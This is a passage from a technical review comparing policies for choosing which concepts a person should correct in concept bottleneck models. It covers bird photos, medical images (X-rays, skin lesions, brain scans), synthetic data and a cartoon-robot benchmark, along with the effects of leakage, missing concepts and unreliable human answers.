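A photograph may also hide the attribute, for example when the wing is behind a branch or the belly faces away from the camera. Recording a hidden attribute as absent confuses "I can't see a black wing" with "the wing isn't black". For a black tern with a hidden wing, this replaces a correct prediction of black with 0, and f then receives the description of a different bird. In Shin and colleagues' test, this practice raised the error more than sevenfold.

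Shin and colleagues' main CUB results can't include this mistake, because the error there falls to zero once the human has corrected every concept. They advise against correcting a concept when the part isn't visible. The model can then keep g's prediction and the policy can move on to another question, but the person has still spent time looking. A realistic experiment would count that time even though it produced no answer.

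The uncertainty score and CooP both tend to ask about hidden parts. Chauhan and colleagues present this tendency as a strength of CooP, and it is one with majority voting, because the simulated person always has an answer. A real person would often have to answer "I can't tell", so the standard CUB experiments probably overstate the advantage of both policies over random choice.

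## How much each policy recovers on medical images

In medical image datasets, unlike in CUB, two patients with the same diagnosis can have different recorded findings, so a simulated answer describes the individual patient rather than a typical member of the class. Most of the evidence for comparing correction policies comes from three datasets, and the studies measured success differently.

| | Knee X-rays (OAI) | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Skin photographs (SkinCon) |
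|---|---|---|---|
| Label | arthritis grade, four levels | normal or abnormal | benign or malignant |
| Concepts | 10 graded findings | 13 yes-or-no findings | 22 yes-or-no attributes |
| Measure | accuracy, or root mean square error | AUC | average of the two per-class error rates |
| Source of the answers | radiologists' readings | a program that reads radiologists' reports | dermatologists' labels |
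| Best practical policy | CooP at first, then reinforcement learning by a small margin | CooP | expected change, by a small margin |

### Knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten concepts first, which lowered the root mean square error from 0.435 to about 0.3 for the independent model and from 0.418 to about 0.3 for the joint one. Each correction reduced the error by roughly 0.06, and together they removed about half of the squared error. Koh and colleagues tried only one order on these images, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing the right two concepts.

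The benefit of corrections also depended on the form of the label predictor f. When Koh and colleagues replaced their three-layer network with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, although the model had been about as accurate before them. They had no explanation. One possibility is that the grade depends on combinations of findings, such as bone spurs together with a narrowed joint, which a linear f can't represent.

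Chauhan and colleagues treated the four grades as separate categories and measured accuracy on 4,522 test images. CooP clearly beat the greedy fixed order, which beat random choice. Reinforcement learning slightly overtook CooP after the first few questions, but a late lead matters less than an early one if a radiologist would stop after three or four answers.

The reinforcement learning method may have overtaken CooP because it trains its own classifier on partly answered cases, whereas CooP relies on an f trained on complete sets of true values. The ability to plan several questions ahead probably doesn't explain the result, because on the same kind of X-ray, ReCAP came within about 1% of the best possible plan for its own objective while looking only one question ahead.

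Chauhan and colleagues report a gain of 5–10% after five questions across their three datasets. Gains are hard to compare between the datasets because five questions cover half of the findings on the knee X-rays, 38% of those on the chest X-rays and only 18% of the attribute groups on CUB.

### Chest X-rays

On CheXpert, the model predicts whether an X-ray has the label "No Finding". In *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021), 16,974 of about 191,000 images have this label, or 8.9%. A model that called every X-ray abnormal would be right 91% of the time, so accuracy would be a poor measure. Chauhan and colleagues used AUC, which would be 50% for that model.

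CooP had the highest AUC of the practical policies. Reinforcement learning did no better than random choice here, perhaps partly because normal X-rays are rare. A classifier that always gives "abnormal" a probability of 91% has an average loss of 0.30, so perfect answers to all 13 questions could lower the loss by at most 0.30. Such a small reward makes it hard to learn which questions are useful.

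Corrections are unusually powerful here because of how the label is built. Irvin and colleagues' program assigns "No Finding" only if it has marked no pathology as present or uncertain. One positive mention in the report is enough for it to mark a pathology as present. Twelve of the 13 concepts are pathologies. The other is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, which don't count towards the label.

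A single "yes" about any of the twelve pathologies therefore settles the label as abnormal, whereas one answer about a bird photograph usually rules out only some of the species. On a normal X-ray, the label becomes nearly certain only after twelve "no" answers. The greedy oracle has a large advantage on abnormal X-rays because it is given the findings that are present and can start with one of them.

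Under the rule, a real policy gains more from asking about findings that are likely to be present than about findings that are merely uncertain. Suppose g gives lung opacity a probability of 0.8, a fracture 0.5 and everything else zero. If the findings are independent, the chance that the X-ray is normal is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, an entropy of 0.47 bits. Asking about the fracture lowers this to 0.36 bits on average, and asking about the opacity lowers it to 0.20. The uncertainty score would still be highest for the fracture. If f followed the rule exactly, the expected-change score would be highest for the opacity.

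Corrections probably look more helpful in this experiment than they would be in a hospital, because the concept labels and the "No Finding" label share mistakes. When Irvin and colleagues tested the program that produces these labels on a set of reports, it scored 0.769 for "No Finding" on F1, a measure that combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected. If the program misses the only fracture in a report, it marks the fracture as absent and labels the X-ray "No Finding". The simulated human then answers "no fracture", the model moves towards "normal", and this is scored as an improvement. A radiologist who saw the fracture would give the opposite answer and appear to make the model worse.

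The gains also depend on the kind of model. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested corrections on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, another large collection of chest X-rays. Models that added a concept layer to an already trained network improved slightly, stayed the same or got worse when concepts were corrected. Ordinary networks didn't respond to corrections until they were fine-tuned to do so, after which they did better than the standard concept bottleneck model.

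### Skin photographs

Shin and colleagues ran the same policies on SkinCon as on the CUB bird images. With an independently trained model, choosing concepts by expected change reduced the error fastest among the policies a real system could use. But it beat random choice by less than the informed policies did on CUB.

The small lead of expected change is also uncertain. About 63 of the roughly 485 test photographs show malignant lesions. Because the measure gives the two classes equal weight, one malignant lesion changes the error by 0.8 percentage points, so a few lesions could change which policy comes first. Shin and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from having so few malignant cases.

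Models that round each concept prediction to yes or no before passing it to f started with a higher error than the usual kind, which passes on probabilities. The gap closed much faster when people corrected the most uncertain concepts first than when they corrected concepts at random. This makes sense because rounding distorts uncertain predictions most. It changes 0.55 by 0.45 but 0.95 by only 0.05, so correcting the uncertain concepts removes most of the distortion.

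With sequential or joint training, corrections increased the error under every policy. The joint model's error was already low before any corrections. Shin and colleagues tried four values of λ, the weight on concept accuracy in joint training, from 0.01 to 5, and corrections didn't help with any of them. For these models it is best to make no corrections, so a better selection policy can't help.

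They suspect leakage, together with a concept list that is too short.

### The limit set by missing concepts

Even for the independent model, the error stayed at around 29% with all 22 concepts correct, and no order of questions can end lower.

The reason is that benign and malignant lesions can have identical concept values. Suppose two lesions are both scaly plaques and match on the other 20 concepts as well, but only one is cancer. The plain model has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. With the two classes weighted equally, the lowest error that any f can reach is

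½ × sum over concept patterns of min(share of benign lesions with the pattern, share of malignant lesions with it).

For example, the only concept might be an ulcer, present in 60% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. The sum would then be 0.2 for "present" plus 0.4 for "absent", and the lowest error would be 30%. The best rule, calling ulcerated lesions malignant, would miss 40% of the cancers and wrongly flag 20% of the benign lesions.

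By this formula, an error of 29% corresponds to an overlap of 58% between the two classes. The true overlap may be smaller, because Shin and colleagues used a single linear layer for f, which can't use every combination of concepts. Each class also includes many of the 114 diseases in SkinCon's photographs, so lesions in the same class can look very different.

Shin and colleagues tested the effect of missing concepts on synthetic data. With every concept available, corrections brought the error to zero. When they removed a random half of the concepts from the model, the error was still about 13% once all the remaining concepts were correct.

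*NeRD* (2026) reports a similar result on Derm7pt, another skin-image dataset. Its model writes out its reasoning about the concepts before giving a diagnosis. The experiment took the 73 cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong, replaced the wrong concepts with the dataset's values, and had the model diagnose the lesion again. This took 2.26 corrections per case and raised accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%. If the test set has 395 images, which fits these percentages, the corrections fixed 20 of the 73 diagnoses and left 53 wrong even though every concept was now right. The concept set could lack information needed for the diagnosis, or the model could be drawing the wrong conclusion from the right concepts.

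The total gain from corrections also limits how much their order can matter. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing every wrong concept raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. Order could therefore matter for the nodules. Correcting the masses' concepts gains almost nothing, either because the concepts add little to the diagnosis or because the model's concept mistakes seldom affected it.

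### An ordered policy on brain scans

Few studies have yet compared correction orders on medical images. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) compares them on 361 pairs of brain scans from 91 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Its 18-concept model measures the tumour in an earlier and a later scan, computes the percentage changes, and classifies the response to treatment into four categories, from complete response to progression. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four categories.

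Without corrections, the model scored 0.477. Averaged over one to eight corrections, it scored 0.576 when the most helpful concepts were corrected first and 0.392 when concepts were corrected in random order. Nearly half of this gap comes from random corrections making the model worse. In random order, the score fell below its starting value once more than two concepts were corrected.

Tarek and colleagues attribute the decline to partial corrections of related measurements. Suppose a tumour has a volume of 10 cm³ in both scans, but the model estimates 30 cm³ each time. The estimates are wrong, but the change between them is correctly zero. If a person corrects only the later volume, the model calculates that the tumour has shrunk by 67%, which is enough to count as a partial response. Correcting the earlier volume as well removes the mistake. A policy for this model should therefore select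 the two volumes for correction together.

Tarek and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much each correction helped on the same patients they used to test the ordered policy, so a hospital couldn't use that policy. The experiment shows that order can matter a great deal, but a ranking fitted to earlier patients would probably do worse.

The paper's appendix also has a second set of results that doesn't match the first. In this set, the ordered policy's score stays at exactly 0.481 from zero to six corrections, while random choice falls to 0.392. This constant score suggests that the first six corrections changed no predictions. This is possible, because three of the 18 concepts had no measurable influence on the output and two more already held their recorded values. If so, the ordered policy beat random choice only by avoiding harmful corrections.

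Missing concepts appear to limit this model too. Tarek and colleagues applied the standard clinical thresholds to the recorded measurements and missed 41% of the progressions and all 26 complete responses. They suggest that the experts who assigned the labels also considered steroid treatment, the patient's general condition and disease that can't be measured on a scan. The measurements themselves come from a program that outlines the tumour automatically.

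### Comparison with birds

The best evidence that the choice of policy matters less on medical images comes from Shin and colleagues, who ran the same policies on bird photos (CUB) and skin images (SkinCon). On CUB, the uncertainty score needed 12 corrections to halve the error, and random choice needed 43. On SkinCon, a model that started by guessing would have an error of 50%, and even correcting all 22 concepts would not halve it. Chauhan and colleagues' summary figures cover both birds and X-rays, so they don't show a clear difference between the two.

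The number of concepts probably explains part of the difference. If only one correction matters, a random order reaches it after (k + 1)/2 questions on average, where k is the number of concepts, while a perfect order reaches it with the first question. In this simple case, a policy can therefore save at most 4.5 questions on average on the knee X-rays, 6 on the chest X-rays, 10.5 on the skin photographs and 55.5 on CUB.

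Missing concepts also reduce the benefit of choosing well, because they lower the total gain available from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested an embedding model on CUB with all 112 concepts and with only 22. After a quarter of the concept groups had been corrected, CooP led random choice by 5.0 percentage points with 112 concepts and by 3.0 with 22. The shorter list also held less information about the species, so this comparison can't separate the effect of missing concepts from the effect of having fewer to choose from.

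The evidence about labels drawn from reports is weaker and concerns only CheXpert. These labels can make concepts harder to predict from the image, since a report may mention things that the image barely shows. Poor predictions then make it harder to choose the next question. But the rule that defines "No Finding" makes choosing well more useful, because one well-chosen question can settle the label. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

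### Answers from clinicians

No published study appears to have compared selection policies by having clinicians answer the questions. Chauhan and colleagues ran no experiments with people. Koh and colleagues suggested that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but they simulated the answers with stored readings, mostly by a single radiologist. *NeRD* describes its experiment as clinician intervention, but the answers came from the dataset, and the experiment corrected only cases already known to be misdiagnosed.

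For *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a breast radiologist and a sonographer independently described ultrasound images in six standard fields, such as the outline and orientation of a lump, without seeing the diagnosis or the model's predictions. A senior reader settled their disagreements. The experiment used these descriptions to test all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the fields. It compared training methods, not selection policies.

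Even with these answers, some corrections made the diagnosis worse. Lai and colleagues therefore measured harm, the average increase in loss from corrections that worsen the prediction, separately from useful gain, the average decrease in loss from corrections that improve it. Training a model to do well after the worst possible set of corrections, rather than the average set, reduced harm. But in all 21 comparisons where the two models started from the same predictions, it reduced useful gain by more than it reduced harm.

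Selection policies need the same two measurements. A policy that selected only irrelevant concepts would never do harm, so it would look good on a model where random corrections are harmful. The flat curve in Tarek and colleagues' appendix may be an example.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians made the corrections. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten SkinCon photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They could see the model's predictions for 22 concepts and change any of them with a slider. Seven doctors did so, making 93 changes across about 32 of the 120 diagnoses.

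Only 48 of the changes looked like corrections, where the doctor moved a concept close to 0 or 1 and left it there. In the other 45, the doctor chose an intermediate value or changed the same concept more than once, often to see how the model would react. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate or left their accuracy about the same, but they generally did not improve the model's diagnoses, and just 14 altered the predicted label. Doctors who used the sliders made the right diagnosis 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

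Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors give weight to different concepts. The short concept list may be another reason, since Shin and colleagues found a high error with the same number of SkinCon concepts even when all were correct. On the photographs where doctors used the sliders, they chose which concepts to change and changed 2.5 of the 22 on average. No group received suggestions from a selection policy about which concepts to check.

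## Conditions that change which policy is best

The uncertainty score did much better than random choice on the CUB bird photographs, while the expected-change score was narrowly the best on the skin photographs. The datasets differ in image quality, number of concepts, how fully the concepts determine the label, and how much members of a class vary. Comparing the two datasets can't show which of these differences matters, so Shin and colleagues generated artificial data and changed one property at a time.

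### Noise, missing concepts and variation

Each artificial dataset has 100 classes and 100 yes-or-no concepts. Each class has fixed concept values, about 80% of them "no", as on CUB. The classes come in groups of lookalikes, with two classes per group unless the experiment varies the group size. Classes in a group start from the same values, and a different one is flipped for each class, so any two lookalikes differ in exactly two concepts. The input is a random mixture of the concept values plus noise.

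With very little noise (a variance of 0.1), the model makes almost no errors and needs no corrections. At a variance of 0.5, two corrections chosen by the uncertainty score halve the error, while at 2.0 it takes 17.

At that highest noise level, the uncertainty score also falls behind the other scores. Shin and colleagues suspect that when the concept predictor g is very inaccurate, its uncertainty no longer tracks its errors. If noise hid the input completely, g could at best output each concept's frequency, which is the same for every image. The uncertainty score would then rank the concepts in the same order every time, starting with the one whose frequency is closest to one half, without using the label predictor f. A score that uses f would at least rank concepts higher if they matter for the label.

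Noise in the training labels can have the opposite effect. When Park and colleagues added noise at levels of 20% and 30%, correcting even one badly affected concept could raise label accuracy by around 10%, and the uncertainty score was a good way to identify these concepts. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model towards parameters whose loss stays low under small changes. With this method and five corrections, a model trained at 20% noise was nearly as accurate as one trained on clean labels. The uncertainty score can therefore still be useful when the concept predictor g is damaged, provided that g's errors occur where its predictions are uncertain.

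Missing concepts limit every policy. When Shin and colleagues removed a random half of the 100 concepts, an error of about 13% remained, and the design of the data explains it almost exactly. Two lookalike classes differ in only two concepts, and both are removed about a quarter of the time. The model then has to guess between two identical codes and is wrong half the time, which gives an error of 12.4%.

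Variation within a class sets a similar limit. In the most varied dataset, each concept value had a 30% chance of being reversed in each example. Two lookalike classes differ in two concept values. Both values are reversed in 9% of examples, which makes those examples look like the other class. Only one is reversed in 42% of examples, where the model has to guess between the two classes and is wrong half the time. The lowest possible error is therefore 9% + 21% = 30%, even if a person corrects every concept. The uncertainty score also performed worse than the other scores on this dataset.

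### Classes that resemble each other

The size of the groups of lookalike classes changed the ranking most clearly. The entropy score, which favours questions expected to make the label more certain, did worse than random choice when no class had a lookalike, but it beat every other score usable in a real policy when the groups had ten classes.

Shin and colleagues' explanation is that lowering the uncertainty about the label helps to separate the classes within a large group. Suppose the model has narrowed the label down to one group of ten equally likely classes. Each class reverses one concept, and only those ten of the 100 concepts can tell the classes apart. Asking about one of them lowers the label's entropy by 0.47 bits on average, while asking about any of the other 90 doesn't lower it at all. The uncertainty score doesn't depend on whether a concept separates the classes, so choosing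 by it can waste questions on blurred concepts that all ten share.

The paper doesn't explain why the entropy score fails without lookalikes. One possible reason is that the codes of two unrelated classes differ in about 30 concepts, so a model that picks the wrong class has probably made several concept errors. It then needs corrections that first make it less confident in its answer, and the entropy score gives a low rank to the questions that would produce them.

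Lookalikes also make each correction more effective. With the uncertainty score, halving the error took 12 corrections without lookalikes and five with groups of ten, although the final error was higher with the groups. Someone choosing a policy can check in advance whether the model's mistakes are mostly confusions within small sets of similar classes.

### How the model was trained

Shin and colleagues found that corrections on CUB generally helped most with independent training. The training method also changed the ranking of policies. With sequential or joint training, the entropy score did worse than random choice, and it also became much less effective on the artificial data.

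This probably happens because the score relies on f's output for inputs that f has never seen. To score a question, it sets the concept to each possible answer and measures how confident f's prediction becomes. An f trained only on predicted values can give the wrong class high confidence on such an input, and the entropy score would count that confidence as a benefit. The expected-change score relies on the same outputs, but Shin and colleagues report this failure only for the entropy score. Perhaps expected change is less affected because it doesn't specifically reward confidence.

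For some models the ranking hardly matters, as with the jointly trained skin model, which got worse under every policy.

### Robots with a known labelling rule

*Measuring What Matters* introduced a benchmark with a known labeling rule. Its images show two types of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae, triangular ears and pointed feet all count towards Glorp, while knees and elbows count against it. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so g does no better than chance at detecting knees.

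The experiments compare several concept lists. The "oracle" list (unrelated to the greedy oracle) has seven concepts from the rule and leaves out elbows. The "discovered" list has 12 concepts and imitates what people might write down after seeing a limited sample. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, but only six appear in the training images, so the discovered list has one concept for each of those six instead of a single concept for pointed feet.

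The remaining three lists came from automatic methods. One contains discovered concepts labelled by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A language model wrote another, and the last consists of single words ranked by CLIP. The table shows a plain model's percentage accuracy on each list when every correction is true.

| Concept list | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
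| Oracle | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Discovered | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

Each of these results uses responsiveness (the chance that the answers would flip the label) to choose both the robots and the questions. "All" means every concept of the chosen robots. The benchmark shows when choosing well can help, but it doesn't compare policies.

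With the oracle list, a single correction gains 7.3 of the 7.5 available points. The knees concept needs correcting far more often than the others. Choosing by uncertainty score would probably select it too, because g predicts knees only at chance level.

Even with every concept in the discovered list corrected, the model's accuracy is about two percentage points below the 88% reached by an ordinary network without concepts. Four in ten test robots have a foot shape that was absent from training. The true value of all six foot concepts is "no" for these robots, so corrections can't provide the model with information about whether their feet are pointed. With all concepts corrected, the model is right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

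The best number of corrections also depends on the kind of model. ECBM, an energy-based model, predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts afterwards. On the oracle list, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% with one correction and reached 91.0% only after all the corrections were made. Someone with time for only one to three corrections would get higher accuracy from this model by making none.

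A small change to f can remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. In one benchmark scenario, a practitioner sees knees on both types of robot and therefore constrains f so that knees can't count against Glorp. The weight on knees then becomes zero. This raised accuracy before any corrections, because f no longer depended on a concept that g couldn't detect, but it cut the gain from correcting every concept from about 8 points to 1 or 2. A policy that uses f would never select knees for correction in this model, and the lost gain would not show up in the uncorrected accuracy.

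In the same study's second task, models check Sudoku boards against 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Work saved is coverage minus the share of concepts checked. With sharp images, the plain model saved 79.8% of the work without help, 81.9% with up to three checks per deferred board, and 74.5% when a person checked everything. With blurred images, it saved 58.8%, 66.6% and 66.6%. A few checks therefore helped more when g was weaker. Checking everything saved no more work than a few checks on the blurred boards, and seemed to save less than no checks at all on the sharp ones, though results varied a lot between training runs.

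### Testing for leakage with the model's own answers

On all three automatic lists, true corrections made the plain model less accurate. *Measuring What Matters* traced the losses by repeating the corrections with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. If g gave a concept 0.8, the "correction" was "yes". The yes-or-no answers stayed the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from overwriting the value.

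Among the robots that the policy selected, true answers lowered accuracy by 14.7 points on the CLIP-labelled list, and the model's own answers lowered it by 11.3. On the other two automatic lists, both kinds of answers lowered accuracy equally, by 7.8 points on one list and 5.2 on the other. On the oracle list, true answers raised accuracy by 25.4 points, while the model's own answers did not change it.

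The paper concludes that models with automatic concepts rely on leakage, which is probably right, but the test can't rule out a related cause. In these models, a correction sets the concept's score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores. Pushing several scores to such extremes at once could disrupt f's predictions even if the exact scores carried no extra information. Because the test needs no human answers, it is an easy way to find out whether a model can use corrections before choosing a policy.

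Two real datasets gave similar results. On the skin images of Derm7pt, five corrections raised a model trained on clinicians' concepts from 69.0% to 83.8% but lowered a model with CLIP-derived concepts from 69.7% to 60.2%. On 25 CUB species, correcting all 312 attributes raised a model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered the CLIP-based one from 84.8% to 44.5%.

The CUB test used the original marks for each photograph, without majority voting. Shin and colleagues had found that random and uncertainty-based corrections didn't help in that setting. The two results may be compatible, because the first ten corrections in the CUB test gained only about 3 points and most of the improvement came later. The CUB figures come from a single training run.

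### When the person is sometimes wrong

In the results so far, every answer was correct. For the robots, *Measuring What Matters* also tried two sources of answers that are sometimes wrong. One is a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and the other is a language model that sees a sharper image of the robot and is right about 80% of the time overall. On the oracle and discovered lists, the plain model recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections when the expert answered, but only 11% when the language model did.

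The reason is that the language model is right about knees only half the time, and knees are the concept the policy most often selects for correction. When the experimenters swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the results swapped too. With one correction on the oracle list, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model's answers and fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert's. Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful someone's corrections will be.

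Asking the expert for more corrections can also lower accuracy. With the oracle list, accuracy was 88.6% after one correction, 86.6% after up to three and 86.0% after all of them. The extra questions mostly concern concepts that g already predicts well, where an expert who is 80% accurate adds more errors than they remove.

### When a shaky answer is worth less than the model's guess

The toy bird, with probabilities of 0.70 for the wing, 0.95 for the belly and 0.55 for the bill, shows where the limit is. Suppose these probabilities are calibrated, a person is equally likely to answer correctly whether the truth is "yes" or "no", and the answer overwrites the prediction. Asking one question then changes the model's expected accuracy as follows, in percentage points.

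| Person's accuracy | Wing | Belly | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +23.1 | +3.9 | 0 |
| 90% | +15.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | +7.9 | −5.0 | 0 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −9.4 | 0 |
| 60% | −7.2 | −13.8 | 0 |

Asking about the wing helps only if the person is right at least about 70% of the time, which is also g's own accuracy on the wing. For the belly, the threshold is 91%. A birdwatcher who is right 80% of the time is therefore worth asking about the wing, but asking them about the belly will make the model worse. If someone is always right about bellies but only 60% accurate on wings, the belly becomes the better question.

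The losses come from overwriting. A better method is to combine the answer with g's prediction by Bayes' rule. If a person with 80% accuracy says the wing is plain, the probability of a barred wing becomes

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37.

When the wing input is 0.37, f gives A a probability of 0.36, so the label changes to B. If the person is only 60% accurate, the probability of a barred wing is 0.61 and the label stays A. If an 80% accurate person wrongly denies the pale belly, the probability of a pale belly falls only to 0.83, which doesn't change the label either. The wing question keeps its gain of 7.9 points, and the belly question no longer does harm.

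This requires estimating how reliable the person is on each concept. A hospital could do so by comparing a reader's past answers with a panel's. Pugnana and colleagues' deferral rule uses the same kind of estimate but does not account for the effect on the label.

### Adding reliability to the score

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, put the person's reliability into the selection policy itself. Their score for a concept is

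k₁ × uncertainty + k₂ × weight + k₃ × supervisor confidence.

The uncertainty term is the entropy of the average probabilities from several runs of g, each with a random fifth of the units before the concept layer switched off. The weight term multiplies the predicted probability by the total size of f's weights for that concept, much like the gradient contribution. Supervisor confidence represents how far the model can rely on this person for this concept. For example, a histopathologist can recognise disease in many tissues but knows some much better than others.

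On CUB, the confidence came from annotators' ratings, from 1 to 4, of how clearly they could see each attribute. Including it gave the best correction curve of the versions compared. That makes sense, but the annotators gave these ratings while looking at the photograph. A real policy has to predict whether the person will be able to see an attribute before asking about it.

Adding the terms can also lead the policy to ask about the wrong concept. Suppose a person is 60% accurate on wings and always right about bellies. With all three weights set to 1, entropy in bits and the toy model's weights, the wing scores 0.88 + 2.80 + 0.60 = 4.28 and the belly 0.29 + 2.85 + 1.00 = 4.14. The policy therefore asks about the wing, even though overwriting the prediction with the person's answer would lower expected accuracy by 7 points. A larger k₃ would reverse the order, but it would also favour easy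 questions that don't matter. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou consider it unrealistic to expect a validation set for tuning a policy, so it is unclear how to set the three weights. Calculating the expected gain with the person's error rate included, as in the table above, doesn't require them.

### Answers given as probabilities

People often know when they are unsure, so another option is to let them say so. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let people enter a probability, such as 0.7 that a wing is blue, instead of yes or no. The models they tested had difficulty using such answers.

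In one test by Collins and colleagues, a model counted the ones among ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. They blended each digit with its opposite and made the concept corrections correspondingly uncertain. Models trained on fully certain concept labels gained much less from uncertain corrections, and the gain shrank as uncertainty grew. Training on moderately uncertain labels made the models more robust, but training on very uncertain ones did not. When the plain model had only half of the concepts, corrections lowered its accuracy, and uncertain corrections lowered it further.

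On chest X-rays, entering a value above 0 for findings the dataset marks as uncertain worked better than treating them as absent. The benefit may be partly artificial. An uncertain pathology rules out the label "No Finding", so a nonzero value also reveals information about the label.

The CUB annotators marked their confidence as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These words have to be converted to numbers, and the number chosen for "probably" could greatly change accuracy after corrections. Someone who thinks a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be hesitating between only two shapes, and spreading the doubt over every shape also made the corrections considerably less useful.

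To get more precise answers, Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For each of the 28 attribute groups, participants chose the plausible options and gave each a probability. Most were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly left many rare options at zero, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. These figures slightly overstate the errors because the study compared answers with the typical values for the species, so a correct description of an unusual bird counted as a mistake.

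People's answers were hard for the models to use, even for embedding models trained on uncertain labels. The greedy oracle, which knew the true species and what each person would answer, raised accuracy quickly with its first choices. Later answers lowered accuracy, and some turned a correct classification into a wrong one. The oracle tended to leave upperparts colour, among other concepts, until last. A policy for real people therefore also needs a rule for when to stop asking.

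The oracle chose different concepts when Collins and colleagues trained the model on uncertain labels, so an order that suits one model may not suit another, even with the same people answering. They tested only random choice and the oracle, so we don't know how the uncertainty score, expected change or CooP would perform with these answers. The photographs were also harder than usual, since about half were ones the models typically got wrong.
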